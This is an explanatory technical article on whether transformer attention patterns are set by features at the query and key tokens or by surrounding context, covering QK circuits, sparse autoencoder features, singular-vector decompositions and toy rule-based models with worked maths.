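# What determines attention patterns in transformers: features of the two tokens or the surrounding text

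## How a transformer decides where to attend

A transformer is a neural network that splits text into small pieces, called tokens, and repeatedly moves information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Components called attention heads move the information. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, want to know what determines these weights. One answer is that each weight depends on properties of the two tokens it connects. Another is that it depends heavily on the text around them.

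### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, but longer words and numbers are often split into several. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). Only the token before "776" makes it part of a year.

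The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, the token's embedding, so every occurrence of a token begins from the same list of numbers. The list had 512 entries in the original transformer and can run to tens of thousands in large models. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a well-known model from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small conventional neural network. Both parts take the vector at a position, compute something from it, and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream:

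$$x_i = \text{embedding of token } i \;+\; \text{everything earlier layers have added at position } i$$

What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

The MLP processes each position separately, with the same weights at every position, so only attention heads move information between positions. If the residual stream at one token contains information about a word six sentences back, one or more attention heads must have moved it there, possibly through intermediate tokens.

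Heads within a layer run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, each working in 64 dimensions. In the standard description, the layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by a final matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head adding its output to the residual stream independently, so researchers can study heads one at a time.

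### From query and key to attention weight

Take one head, a position *q* that reads, and a position *k* that it may read from. The head multiplies the residual stream at *q* by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the residual stream at *k* by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Both are short vectors of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The attention score is their dot product, scaled:

$$s_{qk} = \frac{(W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

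The square root is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, so a head with 64 dimensions would produce scores with a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would push the softmax into a region where learning stalls, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Many theoretical papers drop this factor because it is constant and the weights can absorb it.

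The matrix $W_{QK}$ contains everything the head has learned about where to attend, and researchers call this half of the head its QK circuit. The matrix has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$. A head in the original model could therefore respond to at most 64 independent directions out of 512 on the query side, and the same number on the key side. After training, the matrix is the same for every text the model processes. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_q$ when $x_k$ is fixed and vice versa, so researchers can break it into contributions from pairs of features.

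The formula leaves out two details. Most models add constant bias terms, which one can fold into the weights by giving the residual stream a dimension that always equals one. Most also apply layer normalization, which rescales each residual stream vector before a head uses it, so $x_q$ and $x_k$ here stand for the rescaled vectors. The rescaling uses only the vector at that position, so it doesn't give the rest of the text another way to affect attention.

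A score is not yet an amount of attention. The head computes scores for position *q* against every position up to and including *q* itself, and the softmax function converts them into weights:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The sum stops at *q* because these language models predict the next token, so a mask sets all scores for later positions to minus infinity. The table of weights $A_{qk}$ over a text is the head's attention pattern.

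The other half of the head, the OV circuit, determines what information the head copies from an attended token and how it writes that information into the attending token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat the two circuits as separable. One could run a model once to record all its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the output of the second run would be a linear function of the tokens.

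*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between the OV and QK circuits with an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier method, which froze attention patterns, showed that heads at the final "Aunt" attended to the earlier "Sally" token and copied the name forward. Kamath and colleagues consider this OV explanation correct but not very useful, because it doesn't explain why those heads attended to "Sally" rather than to one of a dozen other tokens. Explaining that requires analyzing the QK circuit.

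### Features and superposition

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector mean little, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the numbers but not the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions. In word embeddings, for example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. A feature here is a direction that stands for some property of the text, and it is active at a position to the degree that the vector there has a component along that direction.

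The definition of a feature is still unsettled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions and advises against settling on one too early. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov et al., 2026) isolates features inside an attention head by contrasting keys that match a query in some property with keys that do not. The paper acknowledges that the researcher chooses this property and that it may not match a distinction the head makes.

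A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but language has more properties than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. "Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated it with a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network fitted in all five at overlapping angles. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference is low as long as few features are active together.

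Superposition can also occur in the smaller space where queries are compared with keys. Lee and colleagues trained single heads of 8 or 16 dimensions to find an item by two hidden properties. When the two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the trained heads packed them into overlapping directions, and parts of one property at the query began to interact with parts of the other at the key. Some of a score may therefore come from this overlap rather than from a meaningful relation between the properties. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in full-size language models.

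To get features back out of superposition, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is its activation (zero for nearly all features at any given position), and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing $x$ accurately and penalizes total feature activation, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, including one for text in Arabic script and several for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Attention heads take their input from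 the residual stream, and Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs there, at every layer.

That formula is only an approximation. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with their main dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit the MLP had given its predictions, though they warned that this number was hard to interpret. Every such decomposition leaves out part of the activations, so any explanation of attention built on SAE features leaves it out too.

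### Two meanings of "token features"

People who say that attention depends on the features of the two tokens can mean different things, and discussions often switch between these meanings.

In the narrow sense, a token's features are the properties that depend only on which token it is, such as "Sally" being a first name, "776" a three-digit number, and "the" an article. These token-identity features are the same wherever the token occurs. In the broad sense, a token's features are all those active in the residual stream at its position, including contextual features that earlier layers have written from the surrounding text.

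Bricken and colleagues found both kinds of feature. Their small dictionaries contained features that fired on every occurrence of a single token and on nothing else, such as the " P" that begins " Pattern". In larger dictionaries, these split into many features for the same token in different contexts. One large dictionary had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. Even in a smaller dictionary, one of the features for "the" was specific to mathematical prose. Such a feature is active at the token "the", but the token alone isn't enough to predict when it will fire.

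Luger and colleagues found a starker case in a text about a trip to Zambia, where a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The two words have no obvious connection, but the pair of features that contributed most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Features at the two positions therefore explain a good part of the attention, although the Zambian feature isn't a property of the word "a" itself.

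The two senses coincide only in the first layer, where nothing has yet been added to the embeddings. Leaving position aside, a first-layer head assigns a fixed score to each pair of vocabulary entries, so for a vocabulary of 50,000 its scores could be listed in a table of 2.5 billion cells. The two tokens therefore determine the score in the narrow sense, where "token" means the vocabulary entry. From the second layer on, that may be false. In the broad sense, where "token" means the vector at that position, the claim is still almost true by definition, because apart from position the score formula contains only $x_q$, $x_k$ and a constant matrix.

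### Three routes for the rest of the text

Suppose an editor leaves two tokens in place and rewrites everything around them. How could the weight $A_{qk}$ between them change? The matrices are constant. That leaves the two residual stream vectors, whatever the model does with position, and the sum under the fraction line in the softmax. The rest of the text has these routes and no others:

1. Earlier layers write something from the text into the residual stream at the query or the key. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this Q-composition when it changes the query and K-composition when it changes the key. The Zambian feature is an instance of K-composition: an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and its OV circuit wrote Zambian features at "a", where the later head's QK circuit picked them up. First-layer heads lack this route.

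2. Position enters the score. A new sentence between the two tokens pushes them further apart, and the score can change for that reason alone. The original transformer added a position signal to the embeddings, so that position travelled in the residual stream with everything else. Other designs, among them the widely used rotary embedding, keep it out of the residual stream and bring it in only when a head compares queries with keys.

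3. Other keys compete in the softmax. A new token with a high score enlarges the denominator and takes weight from every other token, even if $s_{qk}$ has not moved at all. The 2021 framework paper describes the attention pattern as a function of the source and destination tokens, and a footnote adds that strictly it depends on all possible source tokens. Kamath and colleagues list the same point as a limitation of their method, which explains scores and does not directly explain the pattern.

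The surrounding text cannot affect an attention pattern by any other route, because the remaining steps take no input from other positions. The embedding table maps each token separately, and the MLPs and layer normalization operate on one position at a time. Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's patterns as input.

The mask also limits how each part of the text can affect the attention between two tokens. Text after the query has no effect. Text between the two tokens can change the query, the distance and the competing keys, but it cannot change the key, which the model computes only from the key's own position and the text before it. Text before both tokens can change both vectors and add competing keys, but it does not change the distance between the tokens.

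The routes also interact. A competing token's score depends on what earlier layers have written at its position, so a change of context can take weight away from one token by raising another token's score.

Someone can accept that $x_q$ and $x_k$ determine the content part of every score and still hold that the surrounding text determines attention, because much of what those vectors contain comes from that text. The questions worth debating are how much of a head's attention pattern one can predict from a manageable number of features active at the query and the key, how many of those features the tokens' identities alone would have supplied, and how much position and competition among keys change the result.

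## The case that features at the two tokens settle attention

Taken loosely, this view is hard to dispute, because $x_q$ and $x_k$ determine the content part of every score. In its strongest form, the view is that each vector is a sum of features, and that a head attends from one token to another because of a particular feature at the query and a particular feature at the key. Someone with a list of the features active at every position could work out where the head attends without reading the text. The surrounding words would matter only because they help determine which features are present.

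*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) treats tokens as sums of features and assumes that heads attend because of specific features in those tokens. It calls this a minimal, "commonly-adopted" view of model internals. The view also appears in small theoretical models as skip feature-bigrams, rules under which a query with one feature attends to a key with another, wherever the key appears in the earlier text. Much of the view's appeal comes from a short piece of algebra.

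### Multiplying out the score

An SAE splits the vector at a position into features, a constant bias, and an error, which is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For the query and the key:

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i(x_q)\, d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j f_j(x_k)\, d_j + b + e_k$$

With the errors included, both equalities are exact. The score is bilinear, so substituting these sums into its formula gives nine products, just as multiplying two sums of three numbers would. To keep the notation short, write $\langle u, v\rangle$ for $u^\top W_{QK}\, v / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, write $F_q$ and $F_k$ for the two sums over features, and write $G_{ij}$ for $\langle d_i, d_j\rangle$. Then:

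$$\begin{aligned}
s_{qk} ={}& \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\, G_{ij} && \text{(feature pairs)}\\
&+ \langle b, F_k\rangle && \text{(query bias with key features)}\\
&+ \langle F_q, b\rangle && \text{(query features with key bias)}\\
&+ \langle b, b\rangle && \text{(bias with bias)}\\
&+ \langle F_q, e_k\rangle + \langle e_q, F_k\rangle && \text{(features with error)}\\
&+ \langle b, e_k\rangle + \langle e_q, b\rangle && \text{(bias with error)}\\
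&+ \langle e_q, e_k\rangle && \text{(error with error)}
\end{aligned}$$

Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. They compute the terms for one head, one query and one key, then sort them by size. The table $G$ depends only on the head's weights and the SAE's dictionary, so it is the same for every text. The text changes only the errors and the activations that multiply $G$.

Because of the query bias combined with key features, a head can favour certain keys, such as names, whatever the query contains. The key bias combined with query features, the query error or the query bias adds the same amount to the score of every key that the query can attend to. These three terms cancel because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, though the cancellation is only approximate if the model normalizes its vectors between the SAE and the head. The other four error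 terms do not cancel, and nobody can interpret them because the error has no features in it.

Suppose two features are active at each position, with activations 2 and 1 at the query and 1.5 and 1 at the key. Set the biases and errors to zero, and let

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each cell below is a query activation times a key activation times the matching entry of $G$.

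| | Key feature 1 (1.5) | Key feature 2 (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75 | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

The score is 3 − 0.75 + 0.8 = 3.05. The first pair's contribution is 98% of the score only because the other two, each about a quarter of its size, nearly cancel. If another text left key feature 2 inactive and everything else unchanged, the score would drop to 2.25.

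### What the algebra leaves open

The derivation does not require the directions $d_i$ to mean anything. The expansion would work just as well with directions drawn at random or chosen to make the sum short. If the two features in the example are orthogonal unit vectors, there is a different pair of axes for the query, and another for the key, in which the cross terms vanish and the same score becomes 0.89 + 2.16. The total is still 3.05, but no term of size 3 is left, and neither new term belongs to just one of the old pairs.

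So being able to split a score into feature pairs is not evidence that features explain attention. Several separate claims need other evidence.

This view holds only if a few feature pairs account for most of the attention score and people can interpret those pairs. If 100 features are active at each position, the first line of the expansion has 10,000 terms, and a full decomposition into thousands of small terms would not explain the score. If people can't interpret the large terms, the decomposition only rewrites the score in different notation.

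The same pair of features also has to act alike in every text. Part of this follows from the algebra, because $G_{ij}$ is constant. But feature $i$ may not mark the same property in every text, and a pair that decides where a head attends in one text may be outweighed by other pairs in the next.

Finally, for features at the two tokens to settle attention, a key's score must determine its weight. A key with a score of 3.05 gets 95% of the attention if the only other key scores 0, and about 12% if the other key scores 5. The expansion explains the 3.05 in both cases, but not the difference in weight.

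Normalization complicates the claim about constancy. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. One can fold every step except the division into the weights and the bias. The division is a problem because the divisor depends on everything present at that position. To handle this, Kamath and colleagues linearize the normalization layer and pass the feature vectors through the result before computing the terms. The simplest way to linearize is to hold the divisor at the value it took in the text under study.

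That keeps the expansion accurate for one text, but a pair's contribution then depends partly on other features. If a feature that this head ignores becomes active at the key and doubles the divisor there, every contribution halves, and the score in the example falls from 3.05 to about 1.53.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The algebra works with any directions, so someone has to choose which to use. Kamath and colleagues used features from SAEs trained on the residual stream. The argument for SAEs rests on superposition, because when there are more features than dimensions, any set of orthogonal axes will mix them, while an SAE dictionary can have as many entries as necessary. SAE features also exist independently of any one head, so a single label can describe the same direction when an earlier layer writes it, when this head reads it and when it later affects the output.

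As alternatives to residual-stream SAEs, Kamath and colleagues considered training a replacement for the attention layers or training SAEs on the layers' outputs. They set both aside for now because reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until the error terms dominated the attributions. Residual-stream SAEs still produced errors, but smaller ones.

An SAE is also trained to reproduce the whole vector, while a head reads at most $d_{\text{head}}$ directions of it. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a dictionary for the QK circuit itself. In the discussion under that post, they described a brief side experiment in which an ordinary reconstruction dictionary needed about 16,000 entries, roughly as many as a residual-stream SAE, to reproduce attention patterns comparably well. They suspected that much of the variation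 in a head's own small space comes from the residual stream and doesn't affect attention. They also said they had probably not trained these dictionaries optimally, so the number is only weak evidence.

### A table computed from weights alone

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used SAE features but no text. In three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they multiplied every feature's direction at one layer by the query and key weights of each head in the next. This gives the table $G$ for every possible pair of features, active or not. They describe the entries as structural potentials, which become contributions to a score once a text supplies the activations.

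To find features that specialize in directing attention, they applied a softmax along each row of the table, as if every feature in the dictionary were a separate key. A feature counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten key features received more than 95% of its simulated attention. It counted as a key hub if the ten query features that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their simulated attention on average. Both kinds appeared at every depth in all three models. Few features qualified in any one head, but many qualified in at least one, so a typical specialist plays that role in a handful of heads.

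They then checked the table against real runs. For each specialist, they took the prompt that activated it most, set the feature to zero, and measured how attention changed in the relevant head. As a control, they removed a non-specialist feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Across 35 sets of up to 100 comparisons, removing a query specialist typically had between 43 and 2,161 times the effect of removing its control. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

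This is good evidence that the table reflects something causal. It doesn't show that a few pairs add up to the score, because the test only compared features expected to matter with features expected not to. The simulated softmax is also unlike attention in a real text, where the softmax is over positions that each have many features active at once.

Normalization is harder to handle here because without a text there is no divisor to hold fixed. Liu and Deng normalized each feature's direction separately, as if it were the only thing in the residual stream, and argued that their conclusions depend on the ranking of features. They compared the resulting scores with unnormalized ones in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B and found an average rank correlation of at least 0.90. This supports the ranking, but neither set of scores uses the divisor the model would apply in a real text. Their derivation also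 leaves out the SAE's error.

The tables are less encouraging about whether people can interpret the pairs. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams*, an earlier and self-described quick project on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, reports that connections between features were often somewhat meaningful, and that those in the OV circuits were generally easier to interpret than those in the QK circuits. Liu and Deng sorted features by whether they promote a coherent cluster of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". About a quarter did in the Gemma models, and in most layers the other features interacted more strongly with queries and keys. Llama's early layers showed the reverse for features that recognize input tokens. The features that are easiest to name are therefore often not the ones that most influence attention, though the others may still be interpretable, since a feature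 can be meaningful without promoting a coherent cluster of tokens.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

The other main approach takes its directions from $W_{QK}$. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_q^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_k)$$

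In these sums, $k$ numbers the pieces; elsewhere it stands for the key position. The $u_k$ are perpendicular directions for the query, and the $v_k$ are perpendicular directions for the key. The two sets generally differ, as *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes. Each $u_k$ interacts only with its own $v_k$, with a strength given by the singular value $\sigma_k$. The axes that turned the worked example into 0.89 + 2.16 are the singular vectors of $G$.

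A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 such terms, with no cross terms and no error. Finding them requires no training and no choices by the researcher. If the whole residual stream were rotated, then unlike individual coordinates, the singular vectors would rotate with it.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small, which has 64 dimensions per head. They folded the bias terms into the matrix. To handle normalization, they folded the learned gains and constants into the weights, centred the matrices that write to the residual stream so that subtracting the mean had no effect, and applied each token's own divisor when computing contributions. They tested the model on 256 prompts of a standard kind, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". They looked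 at cases where a head put more than half its attention on a single token other than the first.

The score typically came from 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often from just two or three. The number varied with the head's task. A head that attends to the previous token used mostly one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as one would expect if it has to compare whole tokens. When a head was not attending strongly, it used a consistent but quite different set of terms. The counts were also small for short passages from The Pile, a general collection of text.

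The counting rule makes these numbers look somewhat better than they should. Franco and Crovella found the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, treated it as noise, and counted the remaining terms. A score made of 10, 4 and −4 would therefore count as one term, even though the 4 and −4 that cancel are not small.

Later work by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella addresses that worry. They used a measure of sparsity that ignores signs, so opposite terms cannot cancel, and tracked it through the training of Pythia-160M, a small open model. In heads known to matter for the same name-completion task, the decomposition became sparser as training went on. The effect disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values unchanged. The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values (as in the worked example, where the 2.16 comes from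 the smaller one), so the sparsity isn't a side effect of a few large singular values.

To get closer to the softmax's output, they also decomposed a key's score minus the average score of the other keys, which they call relative attention. It is positive whenever a key gets more than an equal share of attention. It can also be positive when a key gets less, because another key with a much higher score can take nearly all the attention while the first still scores above the average. In the Pythia heads studied, one to four singular vectors were usually enough to reconstruct relative attention.

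Franco, Loughridge and Crovella used a small network to show that a head's singular vectors can line up with features during training. The network had to store 20 features in ten dimensions and attend whenever one chosen feature was at the query and another was at the key. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Intuitively, this happens because $W_{QK}$ has to turn the key feature into something close to the query feature, while responding weakly to everything else. The chosen features also moved to right angles with all the others, which reduced interference. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to attend to, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors in the same way.

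They proved a version of this for one pair. The trained singular vectors point along the features if the whole set of features is spread evenly through the space, and otherwise they do so after a correction for the uneven spread. Real features are spread unevenly, but the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features in the toy model was still above 0.75 when the unevenness was close to the worst they measured in GPT-2.

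The experiment is limited because its training target was a sum over feature pairs, so the head had to attend by feature pairs to succeed. It shows that singular vectors would reveal such pairs if heads work this way, but not whether heads in language models do. Sparse decomposition was found in Pythia and GPT-2, as predicted, but this evidence is indirect because nobody knows those models' real features in advance.

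### Which basis belongs to the model

Both camps claim to have found the model's own features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella object that SAEs take a lot of compute to train, have known defects, and learn from activations alone, ignoring the weights that use them. Liu and Deng partly address this in their table by running SAE features through the weights, but the dictionary still comes from activations. The SAE camp can reply that a head has only 64 perpendicular pairs of singular vectors, so if it responds to more than 64 properties, some must share a singular vector. Lee and colleagues, whose contrastive method needs no SAE or other training, produced this sharing in small heads. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also saw some of it in their toy model, though most singular vectors stayed aligned.

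The two descriptions are easy to convert into each other, which makes the disagreement narrower than it looks:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (d_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top d_j)$$

Each entry in the SAE table is a sum over singular vectors, and each singular term is a sum over SAE pairs. A dictionary of 4,096 features gives a table of nearly 17 million entries, but a head with 64 dimensions limits the table's rank to at most 64, so the head can't set the entries independently. Many entries must be by-products of others, so a non-zero entry is weak evidence that training favoured that pair.

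The choice between singular vectors and SAE features affects whether the empirical claims are true. The claim that a few terms dominate can hold for singular vectors and fail for SAE pairs in the same head on the same text, because one singular direction may combine several SAE features. Counting three singular terms is therefore a different finding from counting three SAE pairs. Franco and Crovella called the SVD complementary to SAEs and left the relation between them for later study.

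Singular vectors are few by construction, so their readability needs more evidence than their small number does. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split the singular terms further, according to which earlier part of the model produced each contribution, and call the results signals. They had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and had a judge model test the description against other texts. On name-completion prompts, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing meant only that the judge accepted the description more often on the signal's strongest texts than on random ones. Median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 for the three models, against 0.76 for SAE features in an earlier study by other researchers. The lower scores in the largest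 of the three models raise doubts about using the method on still larger ones, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

The same paper handles the gap between scores and weights better than its predecessors. Franco, Rohr and colleagues removed signals until the attention weight, after the softmax, fell below a threshold, so a signal counted only if it raised a key's score relative to those of other keys. The traced circuits were two to ten times smaller than those from an earlier method that used scores. The paper also rewrites the score so that a single $W_{QK}$ works for models with bias terms and rotary position embeddings, by moving both into the token vectors.

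Their results on prompt format suggest that the same pair of tokens can interact through different features in different texts. One head in GPT-2 small copies the right name to the end of the sentence, whether it is the first or second of the two names. When it comes second, the head relies on a signal that the describing model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, that signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. Features at the two tokens account for the attention in both cases, but a researcher who had studied only one word order would have listed the wrong features for the other.

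## Toy models built on the feature view

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, which makes it hard to test whether heads attend based on pairs of features. Toy models avoid this problem by specifying the features in advance. If a head's scores depend only on which features are at the query and which are at the key, one can write its behaviour as a list of rules, choose weights that carry them out, and calculate how many rules the head can follow before the errors become too large. This calculation shows what a head could do, but trained heads may do something else.

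### Skip-trigrams

The simplest case is a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, where a token's identity supplies all its features apart from position.

Elhage and colleagues showed how to multiply such a model out into separate paths from input to output. A transformer's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, for being the next token. Write $W_E$ for the embedding table, $t_k$ for the token at position $k$, and $W_{OV}^h$ for the matrix that sums up the OV circuit of head $h$. The logit of a candidate token $c$ after position $q$ is then

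$$\text{logit}(c) = (W_U W_E)_{c,\,t_q} + \sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A^h_{qk}\, (W_U W^h_{OV} W_E)_{c,\,t_k}$$

The first term depends only on the current token and can record, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term involves an earlier token, the current token and the candidate. The QK circuit sets how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one, and the OV circuit sets how much the earlier token then raises or lowers the candidate's logit. Elhage and colleagues call these three tokens a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the earlier token from the current one.

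Elhage and colleagues read many of these triples directly off the weights. After "Israel" and later "K", one model raised the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Most of the triples were a form of copying. For example, the tokenizer had a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". At "R", some heads attended back to " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph". To count copying heads, Elhage and colleagues looked for positive eigenvalues in each head's map from attended token to logits, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, though a head's map can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

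The factored form also predicts mistakes. One table covers the current and earlier tokens and the other covers the earlier token and the candidate, so no entry covers all three. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and to raise both "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep". It therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind often. The direct path can partly correct them by favouring "mind" after "in".

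"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is fully understood but there are far too many entries to keep in mind. The comparison slightly overstates how well the model is understood, because the formula contains attention weights, while the QK table lists scores. How much a skip-trigram contributes depends on the other tokens in the text, and scores in different queries' rows are not on the same scale.

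### Rules about features

In deeper models, a token's residual stream contains more than its embedding, so rules about vocabulary entries are not enough. The researcher jake_mendel, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and two co-authors worked on a version of these rules that uses features instead of tokens. Each rule, called a skip feature-bigram, is a pair $(i, j)$ with feature $i$ at the query and feature $j$ at the key. For example, a rule might link a query position where a surname is expected next to keys that are part of a person's name.

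Each feature in this model is boolean, with activation 1 if it is present at a position and 0 if it is absent, and only a few are present at once. Given a set $B$ of rules, the task is to choose $W_{QK}$ so that the attention score between any two positions equals the number of rules the pair satisfies. The weights absorb the factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

Suppose first that there is no superposition, so that every feature has its own direction $d_i$ of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The solution is a sum of outer products, one for each rule:

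$$W_{QK} = \sum_{(i,j)\in B} d_i\, d_j^\top, \qquad s_{qk} = \sum_{(i,j)\in B} (x_q^\top d_i)(d_j^\top x_k)$$

The first bracket is 1 if feature $i$ is present at the query and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if feature $j$ is present at the key and 0 otherwise, so their product is 1 only when both features are present. The head's table $G$, from the expansion of the score, has a 1 for every pair in $B$ and a 0 everywhere else.

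With three features and the two rules (1, 2) and (3, 1), the matrix is

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A query with features 1 and 3 scores 1 against a key with only feature 2, because that pair satisfies the first rule. It scores 2 against a key with features 1 and 2.

The rank of $W_{QK}$ limits which sets of rules a head can check exactly. Each rule adds an outer product of rank 1, and if no two rules share a feature on either side, the rank of the sum equals the number of rules. The rank cannot exceed $d_{\text{head}}$, so a head with 128 dimensions can check at most 128 such rules exactly, however wide the residual stream is. Rules that share features can sometimes be combined into a block that needs only rank 1. For example, the four rules that link feature 1 or 2 at the query with feature 3 or 4 at the key fit into one outer product,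 $(d_1 + d_2)(d_3 + d_4)^\top$. The rank therefore limits the number of blocks, and in an arbitrary list of rules most blocks contain a single rule.

### Trading accuracy for more rules

A head can check many more rules if its scores can be slightly wrong. Suppose the features now outnumber the $d_{\text{resid}}$ dimensions of the residual stream, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. In the toy model, the directions are random. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{resid}}}$, or 1/64 for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

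The construction starts by adding up one outer product per rule, with no regard for rank. Call the result $\hat{W}$. Next, choose $d_{\text{head}}$ random directions, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects any vector onto the space they span. Projection shortens vectors, so multiply $P$ by $d_{\text{resid}}/d_{\text{head}}$ to compensate and call the product $R$. The head's matrix is

$$W_{QK} = \hat{W} R, \qquad s_{qk} = \sum_{(i,j)\in B} (x_q^\top d_i)(d_j^\top R\, x_k)$$

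Its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, because that is the rank of $R$.

When a query and a key satisfy a rule, that rule should contribute 1. The first bracket is 1, and the second is $d_j^\top R\, d_j$. If $d_{\text{resid}} = 4096$ and $d_{\text{head}} = 128$, projection keeps on average 128/4096, or 1/32, of a vector's squared length. $R$ multiplies the result by 32, so the contribution is close to 1, with a typical error of about 0.12.

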